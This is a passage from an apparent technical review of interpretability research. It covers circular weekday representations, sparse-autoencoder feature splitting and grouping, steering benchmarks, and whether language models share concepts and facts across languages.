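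"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether models use the rings by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". It moves the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the ring and sets everything outside the ring's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the ring contains most of what the models use there to identify the day. GPT-2 has the same rings but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so having a ring doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

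### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of what distances on such shapes mean. They assume that the cosine between two *nearby* values of a concept depends only on the gap d between them and falls as the gap grows:

cos ≈ 1 − cd²

where c is a positive constant. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, or about 2cd², so the distance itself is about √(2c) × d. Adding up many short steps gives a path whose length is proportional to the total gap, however the curve bends on the way.

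The theory does not guarantee this for the straight-line distance between values that are far apart. Modell and colleagues tested the theory on OpenAI's text embeddings of calendar dates, which form a bent loop. The cosine similarity between distant dates did not reflect how far apart they were in the calendar, but distances measured from neighbour to neighbour along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance.

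GPT-2's representations of years lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with recent years further apart. Distances along the curve have a correlation of 0.99 with distances on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, 1990 is almost five times as far from 1999 as 1900 is from 1909. Modell and colleagues chose the scale after an ordinary count of years had failed to fit, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

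Temperature doesn't repeat in a cycle as days and months do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and the activations followed an open curve from cold to hot. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. Researchers call such smooth, low-dimensional shapes manifolds, though Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

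### From Wednesday to Thursday

Bhalla and colleagues also averaged the activations for each day at layer 19 and moved an activation in small steps from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average. The model's probabilities for the names of the days changed smoothly along the way. Moving along the temperature curve had a similar effect on the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot".

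For days further apart, the route between them matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared a smooth curve fitted through the averages for the seven days with a straight line, at layer 28 of the same 32-layer model. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, whereas along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours.

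If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Wednesday to Thursday is 0.90 from the centre, so the line stays close to the circle. The midpoint from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the outputs differed from those the model normally gives. The total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines.

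However, smooth movement near the output may be weak evidence about earlier layers, because at layer 28 a mixture of two days' activations turns almost directly into a mixture of their scores. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) moved the activation at layer 2 instead. The output barely changed while the activation was near each day, and switched quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might lie in the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring also represents the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the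 hour that the model predicted by about a minute at most, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that were uncertain between two days did not produce activations in the gaps either. A sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the ring but left it in line with one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They also cite work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama answers such questions with base-10 addition, so the model may use the ring to identify a day and calculate in some other way. Because days have only seven distinct values, these results may not apply to temperature or colour, which vary continuously.

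The same study has a more encouraging result for recovery. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered over 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter had therefore come from contexts shifting all seven days together, which supports the earlier suggestion of subtracting that shift. For example, before comparing "nine bricks" with "nine apples", one could subtract the average for one to nine bricks from "nine bricks" and the average for one to nine apples from "nine apples".

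### Feature splitting and absorption

A small dictionary might have one feature that fires on every day of the week, while a larger dictionary trained on the same activations has separate features for Mondays, Fridays and weekends. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where it should because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not fire on "snake" if a feature for snakes already encodes the first letter.

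Modell and colleagues conjectured that curved shapes cause much of the splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out why they would. Suppose the shape is a ring of radius 1 and only one feature can fire at a time. With N evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two neighbouring ones is 180°/N from each, so the error there is sin(180°/N). Seven directions leave an error of up to 0.43. Reducing it to below 0.1 takes 32 directions, and to below 0.01 takes 315.

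Their general result is a lower bound on the number of directions:

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here d is the number of dimensions the concept occupies, k is how many features may fire for it at once (fewer than d), t is the concept's size, ε is the permitted error, and C is a constant. With k = 1, making the error ten times smaller requires ten times as many features for the ring, where d = 2, and a thousand times as many for a concept with d = 4. When k reaches d, greater accuracy no longer requires more features, because d directions can rebuild every point exactly.

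A second cause is the penalty that many autoencoders place on the total strength of the features. Rebuilding a point of length 1 midway between two perpendicular features takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A third feature that points straight at it can rebuild it with a strength of 1, so the penalty is lower with the extra feature even though the first two could already rebuild the point. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof of this does not cover autoencoders that cap the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

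### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curved shape. In compact capture, the same few features fire at every point and act like coordinates. A ring of radius 1 needs only two features, with strengths 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, if the autoencoder's constant vector cancels the added 1s. In shattering, each feature fires on its own stretch of the shape, so each day might have its own feature. In dilution, several overlapping features fire at each point, and the dictionary uses far more features than the shape has dimensions.

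They tested this on artificial data with a known answer. They made 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and spirals, and placed them at random angles in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these sums, and varied the number of features that could fire at once from 3 to 25.

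The dictionary shattered the shapes when the limit on active features was low, diluted them when it was high, and captured them most compactly in between. The exact best limit is less clear, because one chart puts it near four active features while another shows the clearest groups of features at 8 to 16. The higher range makes more sense, since each shape occupies between one and four dimensions, about 2.6 on average, so a sum of four shapes needs about ten features. All 48 shapes together occupy about 126 dimensions, which just fits into the 128 available. Language models probably have to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so compact capture should be harder there.

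Bhalla and colleagues found no compact capture in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens and counted how many features it took to rebuild each shape. The reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which is a sign of dilution. Some of the features for years fired on every year ending in a particular digit, while others marked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company behind the work, describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat that fires at the other end. Someone who examined only one of these features would have no reason to suspect that it was part of a scale.

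### Grouping features by when they fire

To find out which features belong to the same shape, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It treats each feature as a switch s that is +1 when the feature fires and −1 when it does not, and gives each combination of switches a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together, negative if one tends not to fire when the other does, and zero if they are unrelated given all the other features.

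With only two features, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ log[m₁₁m₀₀ / (m₁₀m₀₁)]

where the m's are the same four counts as in the phi coefficient. Take the earlier example of two features that each fire on 100 of 1,000 inputs. If they fire together on 50, J is 0.71. If they fire together only once, instead of the 10 times expected by chance, J is −0.63. Phi is 0.44 in the first case but only −0.10 in the second, because two rare features can't have a strongly negative phi. Couplings are thus better at revealing features that avoid each other, as the pieces of a shattered ring do.

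After estimating the couplings, the researchers group features that are strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively. A small group with mostly positive couplings indicates compact capture, a large group with mostly negative ones indicates shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. On the artificial data, this method recovered the original shapes. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had looked for, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

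They also compared five ways of measuring whether two features belong together, using the three most important features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the concepts, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that the other does. The cosine between the features' directions and the ordinary correlation between their strengths both failed to separate them.

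This is weak evidence against cosine because it rests on nine features. The way Bhalla and colleagues usually select features may also put cosine at a disadvantage. They pick the feature that explains the most variation, remove its direction from the data, and pick the next from what remains, so each new feature tends to point away from the earlier ones. And Engels and colleagues did find the rings of days and months by clustering cosines. But there are reasons to expect cosine to fail even without this comparison. The two features that capture a ring can be perpendicular, and features on opposite sides of a shattered ring can point in almost opposite directions.

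### What this does to the argument from nearness

When a concept has a range of values, its pieces often don't lie close together, contrary to the third step of the argument from nearness. The features for "cold weather" and "extreme heat" can be far apart and still lie on the same curve. A search should therefore go from neighbour to neighbour instead of stopping at the first few, and use the features' firing patterns as well as their directions.

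Firing patterns also have limits. Two features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together by chance on only one token in 100 million, so finding no overlap in ten million tokens is no evidence that they fire together less often than chance would predict. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround because many features in the diluted dictionaries of real models respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

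These shapes also differ from a fractured concept. Monday and Tuesday are different values of one variable, while "nine bricks" and "nine apples" are the *same* value in two contexts. Features for different days are rarely active together because a word can name only one day. A brick-counter and an apple-counter would rarely be active together because texts about bricks rarely mention apples, and the same would be true of a brick-counter and a feature for violins. A strong negative coupling would therefore not distinguish these cases. Matching the two rows of numbers with a few known pairs, as suggested earlier, would be more informative.

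### Learning groups of directions from the start

One can also train the dictionary in groups from the start instead of regrouping its features afterwards. Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions each. For every token, it keeps the 20 groups that respond most strongly and lets all six directions in each vary freely. A whole ring can therefore fit into one group without a penalty for using several directions. A separate penalty shrinks the dimensions that a group does not need.

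They compared this with three standard designs that had the same number of directions and the same limit of 120 active ones:

| Measure | Groups | Best standard design |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which all the main features for a word's first letter fail and another takes over | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in ten families such as months and animals | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting which member of a family a text mentions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
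| Share of the language model's performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting when a feature or group fires | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first and third rows are the fairest evidence for groups, because the first compares single directions in both designs and the third allows each design up to six. The second row favours groups because it compares a whole group with single features. However, the group version's reconstruction is less faithful, losing 1.3% of the model's performance, about four times as much as the best standard design.

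In Mistral 7B, one group arranged the twelve months in a complete ring in calendar order. On prompts that called for a month name, removing that group's directions from the activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a group for a different concept left it at 84.7%. The group affects the output, but it can't be the model's only source of information about months.

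A group can also cover more than one concept. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Treating these related concepts as one would repeat the mistake of merging "dog" with "cat".

### Testing a recovered concept by steering

The shape a method finds for a concept should produce the whole concept and nothing else. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests this on six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Random points from the shape are blended into a model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request, and another language model scores the answers. They can earn up to 2 points each for expressing the concept, for fluency, for following the request, and for the variety of examples across answers. The final score is the harmonic mean of these four scores, so one poor score lowers it sharply.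 For example, three scores of 2 and one of 0.5 give 1.14.

These are the results for days:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve fitted without some of the days | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Flat subspace from differences between days | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
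| Selected dictionary features | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |

The curves and the flat subspace beat a single direction in all three models, as one would expect for a ring. The curves beat the flat subspace less consistently, scoring lower in Llama. Curves fitted without some of the days scored almost as well, which suggests that a few known values of a concept can help locate the others.

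Dictionary features score low partly because of how the benchmark uses them. Appapogu and colleagues draw points around the concept's average activation for flat subspaces, but around zero for dictionary features. In Gemma-3-1B, a random cloud around the average, with no recovered directions, scored 1.39 across the six concepts, compared with 0.99 for dictionary features and 1.59 for the best flat subspace. The random cloud did much worse in the other models, so the directions matter as well as the center. A fair test of regrouped features would start from the same average as the other methods.

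No method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt. The recovered shapes can still be useful for studying fracture, because a prompt can produce the right words without showing how the network represents them.

### Is the network split, or only the dictionary?

The evidence mostly supports the view that all this splitting comes from the autoencoder. The rings and curves are visible in the activations without any dictionary, but the mathematics predicts that a dictionary of single directions will split them. In the artificial data, changing the number of active features was enough to turn capture into shattering or dilution, although the shapes stayed the same.

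Bhalla and colleagues also compared the dictionaries of different autoencoders trained on Llama. The individual features matched poorly, but the dictionaries gave very similar coordinates for the points of a particular shape, such as the one formed by the days of the week.

The researcher's description splits each of these concepts into several features, but the activations represent each one as a whole. Joining the features corrects the description, but it doesn't show that a concept split inside the network could be joined in the same way. Before calling a concept fractured because it has several features, researchers need to plot the raw activations, train a second dictionary of a different type, and test whether moving the activations along the joined shape changes the output in every context. None of these checks would reveal fracture in the weights.

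### Is the space smooth at all?

The other objection is to the idea of a manifold itself. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests whether the vectors around a given token in the input table form a smooth shape. It counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of the token and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth shape, the slope of the plot equals the number of dimensions. In a plane, for example, doubling r quadruples the count, so the slope is 2.

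If the slope changes significantly as r grows, at a significance level of 0.001, the test rejects the hypothesis of a smooth shape. The paper also tests a looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall with distance but not to rise. In GPT-2, the token "#" passed with about 53 dimensions, so increasing r by 10% takes in roughly 150 times as many tokens. The Greek letter φ failed the first test but not the second. Passing does not prove that a token's surroundings are smooth, because the test can only reject a hypothesis.

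This is compatible with the rings, because the test covers the whole vocabulary in all dimensions of the input table, while the ring of days consists of a few tokens' activations in a plane chosen to display them. Some violations may also arise because variants of a word with a capital letter or a space lie very close to it, and the next tokens may be much further away. That gap alone could change the slope.

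The result is still a reason not to assume that points between two neighbouring vectors have meanings between theirs. The days show the same problem in the activations of early layers. Researchers who join the pieces of a concept with a smooth curve should therefore test points between the pieces as well as the pieces themselves.

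## One meaning in different forms: translations and split words

The English "Monday" and the French "lundi" have the same meaning, unlike "Monday" and "Tuesday". A network that learned a separate representation for each translation would have a fractured concept in the strict sense. Translations are useful for testing for fracture because anyone can check in a dictionary which words have the same meaning. Words that a researcher splits in two offer a similar test, because the researcher knows that both parts came from the same word.

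### A concept averaged over several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, one for translating "book" from German into Italian and the other for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. When they did this before layer 12 (of 32), the model still output the Chinese word for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16 it output "limone", Italian for "lemon", and in later layers "libro", Italian for "book". The output language therefore reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the concept does.

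Two explanations fit this result. The model may represent the concept independently of the language, or it may represent "German book" as a unit and have a separate route from each input language to each output language. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took activations at the word to be translated instead, from five prompts with the same concept but different pairs of languages. They averaged these activations and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, at a chosen layer and all later ones. This made the Chinese word for "book" more likely than inserting an activation from a single prompt did. If concept and language were inseparable, the model would be unable to translate the average. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, showed the same improvement.

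One small flaw in the experiment is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so one of the averaged activations came from the word the model was supposed to produce. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They studied EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 26 stages of its training and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. For most language pairs, the average worked at least as well as ordinary translation, even early in training.

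They also tried inserting the activation for a single English word. This worked best at first when the output language was English, but for Chinese and Russian output the average over other languages was as good or better. This suggests that the shared representation isn't just English, because if it were, the English activation should have worked best for every output language.

When native speakers checked the model's output, some of the improvement turned out not to reflect better translation. The French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged activation it produced "attorney", the answer in the test's word list. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging removes the ambiguity. Averaging also stopped the model from copying French words that look English, such as "tour" ("tower"). For the rarest French and Spanish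 words, averaging made translations into English worse.

### When averaging helps

A simple model shows why an average can be better than any of its parts. Suppose each of k pieces is a vector of length 1 that combines a shared direction g with a part of its own:

vᵢ = √ρ g + √(1 − ρ) nᵢ

The nᵢ are perpendicular to g and to each other, so any two pieces have a cosine of ρ. Averaging leaves the shared part at its full size. The separate parts point in different directions, and the squared length of their average is only (1 − ρ)/k. The cosine between the mean of the pieces and g is therefore

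√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For ρ = 0.3, this is 0.55 for one piece, 0.75 for three, 0.83 for five and 0.90 for ten. Even moderately similar pieces can thus together give a good estimate of what they share. These numbers are an illustration, since nobody has shown that the pieces of a fractured concept differ independently.

The formula applies to whatever the pieces share, which need not be the concept. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.3 similarity comes from the concept and the other 0.2 from something irrelevant, such as the language or layout of the prompt. The mean of ten pieces then has a cosine of 0.52 with the concept and 0.74 with the irrelevant direction. Adding more pieces can't raise the cosine with the concept above 0.58. This is consistent with a control by Dumas and colleagues, in which averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not improve translation. Averaging can't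 remove the effect of the languages because all the activations share it. The prompts may also have been so similar that there was little else to average out.

In the example, subtracting the irrelevant part first raises the cosine between the mean of ten pieces and the concept from 0.52 to 0.77. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) applies this method to 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, using activations from NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. It estimates an offset for each language and subtracts it from the activations for every word in that language. Before the subtraction, different concepts were on average only 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept. Afterwards they were 2.46 times as far apart, compared with about 1 for shuffled labels. The improvement was just as large for languages with different writing systems, so shared spelling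 can't explain it. However, NLLB-200 was trained to translate directly between these languages, which encourages shared representations more than an ordinary language model's training does.

If the pieces are unrelated, ρ is 0 and they share no direction, yet each of ten pieces still has a cosine of 0.32 with their mean because the mean includes that piece. Comparing the mean with a piece left out of it avoids this problem. The cosine is then 0 for unrelated pieces and 0.49 in the example with ρ = 0.3. A shared layout could also raise this cosine, even without a shared concept, so the left-out piece should come from a different kind of context.

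### Words cut in two

Language models represent many common words as single tokens, but a researcher can split such a word into several tokens before the model reads it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) did this with 500 words that are single tokens in all five models it studied, splitting "airport" into "air" and "port", for example. It then tested whether the direction of the whole word could be recovered from the model's activations after the model had read the fragments.

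The correct direction for each word came from an existing method called J-lens. It estimates how a small change to a middle-layer activation alters the final activation, averaged over many texts. It then uses this estimate to map the word's output vector back to the middle layer, which gives the direction that makes the model more likely to output the word.

To derive a direction from the fragments, Gong and colleagues put them into a fixed prompt. It asks the model to remember a concept, names the concept, and continues with an unrelated fact, that the capital of France is Paris. They collected the activations from this last sentence and combined them:

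v = Σ αₜ (hₜ − μₜ)

hₜ is the activation at position t of the sentence, μₜ is the usual background at that position, and the weights αₜ sum to 1. Gong and colleagues set the weights using other, single-token words. Only the concept changes from one prompt to the next, so subtracting the background removes most of what comes from France and Paris. The weighted average then strengthens what the positions have in common, as in the formula above. If v is the concept's direction at length 1 plus a leftover a tenth as long, it points at most about 11° away from the concept.

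Finally, they compared v with the directions of all 500 words. The closest was the right one in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. The direction of the first fragment alone, or the mean of both fragments' directions, was right at most 66.8% of the time. In Gemma-3-12B, the mean was right only 23.4% of the time, less often than the first fragment alone (29.0%). Averaging the directions of "air" and "port" doesn't recover "airport" because the fragments are not two noisy copies of the whole word.

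High accuracy at this task doesn't require a very precise direction. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of 499 cosines with random directions would typically be about 0.05, so a cosine of 0.1 with the right word could be enough to pick it out. In a second experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They wrote pairs of prompts that each hint at a concept, such as a black hole, without naming it. They then removed the direction of one prompt's concept from the activations and added the direction of the other prompt's concept. In 16% to 59% of trials, the other prompt's answer entered the model's ten most likely answers and the original answer dropped out. With random directions, this happened in less than 2% of trials.

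The method therefore passes both tests of recovery, identification and intervention, to some extent. But the network itself joins "air" and "port" into "airport" as it processes the text, and the researchers only extract the result from later positions. If a network never combined two pieces of a concept, this method would have no joined representation to extract.

### A shared middle

Whole sentences also become more alike across languages in the middle of the network. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations in four models. At each layer, they calculated the cosine between each sentence and its translation and subtracted the average for sentences that don't match. The difference was positive and largest in the middle layers, even in BLOOM, whose training text has no dominant language.

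A model's dominant language can affect how it represents text in other languages. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages and compared its activations with the output vectors of the next word in Chinese and in English. From layer 17 until almost the last layer, the English word scored higher. In Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, the middle layers leaned towards Chinese even when the input was English.

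They ran a similar test on arithmetic, which is closer to the example of counting. The activation for "5+3" was more similar to that for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with other values, although the two share no numbers. This suggests a shared representation of "eight", but sums with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size. A stricter test would compare expressions whose values differ by only one, such as "5+3" and "two plus seven".

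In 2025 Anthropic traced which features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness fired in all three languages and triggered features for largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. A feature that works in several languages is much better evidence for a single concept than two features that lie close together. However, features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, and the shared features connected more strongly to English words than to words in the other languages.

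The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same overall pattern: highly similar features across languages, followed by language-specific output.

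However, models don't always represent a sentence and its translation with the same concepts. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) groups activations into concepts and measures how much of each sentence's distribution over these concepts reappears in its Mandarin translation. In GPT-2, this overlap was barely higher for translations than for mismatched sentences, while the difference was larger in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. The paper treats this as evidence against the Platonic representation hypothesis. GPT-2 is a weak counterexample because it was trained mainly on English and never learned Mandarin.

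### Facts that stay in one language

A shared representation of "book" doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it learned about books in one language when it is asked in another. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ECLeKTic* with 384 facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For example, German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers asked models about each fact in its original language and in the other 11.

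The best models of early 2025 often failed to transfer facts between languages. When GPT-4o answered a question correctly in its original language, it also answered correctly in another language 67% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the rate was 65%. Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's rate fell to 23.5% when transferring from Portuguese to Japanese. Among seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, larger models recalled more facts, but beyond 14 billion parameters they were only slightly better at transferring them.

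When Goldman and colleagues named the original language in the question, transfer in Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 62% to 70%, and adding the article's title raised it to 76%. Some of the missing facts were therefore in the network, but the model had not retrieved them without these hints.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, turned this into a method. They asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, to consider where a fact comes from, choose a suitable language, work out the answer in it, and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy on the same benchmark by 15 percentage points. Reasoning in the language of the question added only 6 points with the same amount of computation, and always going through English added 9. The method reaches a fact through the language in which the network learned it, but it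 doesn't connect that knowledge across languages, so the model has to repeat the process for every question.

A model that answers a question correctly in two languages may not be using a shared representation of the fact. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier work showing that networks often store a fact twice, once for each language. Most training text contains popular facts in many languages, so a model can learn each copy separately.

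Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ruled this out by controlling what the model read. They took a small English model and trained it further on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. The model then chose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones. These are the results in Persian for facts that each model knew in English:

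| Persian training | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All sentences about the subjects deleted | 39.9% |
| Full text | 59.7% |

Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian, though most didn't, and transfer was more common for subjects that appeared often in the English text. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions scored close to the level of the model without Persian training, while those with 100,000 to 10 million reached 46% to 51%.

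In another version, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the subject's name but none of the facts. Overall accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, even though the new sentences could have taught the model the Persian spelling. They suggest that the model built a shallow, purely Persian representation of the subject, which would be a new fracture. They also note that the repetitive sentences may simply have harmed the training.

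### Two copies of English

English and Persian differ in script, grammar and culture, so it is hard to tell which difference stops a model from sharing facts between them. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed all of these differences. They doubled a model's vocabulary so that every token had a twin, and wrote half the training text in the original tokens and half in the twins. This produced two versions of English with no tokens in common.

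They mixed 2,048 invented facts into the text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each appeared in each language. They then fitted the accuracy in language A to

accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of reading a fact in the other language, relative to reading it in the language of the test. It is 100% if the language makes no difference and 0 if nothing transfers.

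| Languages | Relative value |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two natural languages, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% |
| Two copies of English | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| Two copies, with 20% of each twin's input vector shared | 8.6% |
| Two copies, with 50% shared | 82.7% |
| Two copies, with twins starting from identical vectors | 78.6% |

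The negative values are noise around zero. At 0.9%, training a model on a fact about 110 times in Arabic would help it as much as training it on that fact once in English.

The two copies of English are the clearest example of fracture in the evidence on languages. Every concept exists twice with the same meaning, but knowledge attached to one copy doesn't transfer to the other. The copies also contradict the argument from nearness, because a search among near neighbours would miss every token's twin. Gaber and colleagues found that the two sets of input vectors had similar shapes and that a linear transformation could largely align them, but a token was not close to its twin. The account of word vectors predicts this, because the two copies share no contexts. Natural languages share names, numerals and punctuation, which could connect them as "ski" and "beach" connect the months, though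 in the small models this wasn't nearly enough.

Being close is not enough for facts to transfer, either. Twins that share 20% of their coordinates, with the rest unrelated and similar in size, have a cosine of about 0.2. That is far above chance in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but the facts still barely transferred. In the English–Arabic model, Gaber and colleagues also added a penalty that pulled the activations of parallel passages together, and the relative value rose only to 2.5%. The penalty acted on averages over whole passages, so it may have missed the activations that matter for a particular fact.

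Removing the difference before training helped more. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary gave both languages the same tokens and raised the relative value to as much as 12.6%, 14 times the original figure. A fact in the other language was still worth only an eighth as much as one in the same language. Commercial models learn from far more text, including many translations, which may explain why they transfer facts much better than these models did.

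### What keeps the pieces apart

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when a network unifies two languages. They trained many very small transformers on invented languages whose sentences gave people's birthplaces, years of birth and similar facts. All the models learned the facts perfectly in the language they had read them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

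To see what made the difference, they divided the similarity between sentences stating the same fact in different languages by the similarity between sentences within one language. The score is close to 1 if language makes no difference to the representation. It correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Part of this correlation probably arises because they varied how many facts appeared in both languages, and more shared facts would raise both numbers. But the models that failed went through a recognisable stage early in training when they grouped sentences by language instead of by meaning.

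Blum and colleagues argue that this happens when language is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a network can improve its predictions by identifying the language before it has learned any facts. To test this, they added new facts that made every answer equally common in both languages. Transfer improved, even though no additional fact appeared in both languages. When they instead added the same number of facts to strengthen the link between language and answer, transfer got worse. The split can also be partial, as in one model that transferred years perfectly but not cities.

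The same reasoning suggests that counting might fracture when the subject of a text is easy to recognise and helps to predict the number. For example, people count bricks by the hundred and apples by the handful, so a network might separate the two subjects before it learns to count. One could test this by training small models on texts in which bricks and apples come in the same range of numbers, and comparing them with models trained on texts in which the ranges differ.

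Blum and colleagues also calculated their score from gradients instead of activations. Gradients show how training on a sentence would change each weight, and two sentences with similar gradients rely on many of the same weights. This version of the score had a correlation of 0.94 with transfer. If "nine bricks" and "nine apples" had similar activations but very different gradients, that would suggest a split in the weights.

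## A network that draws a skull: fracture in the weights and attempts at repair

A split in the weights is easiest to see in networks small enough for researchers to inspect everything they compute. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred one of them, much as people breed dogs. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

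### Two routes to the same picture

Each network draws a single picture, pixel by pixel. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A bell curve is symmetric about its peak, so a single neuron that uses one can make a pattern symmetric.

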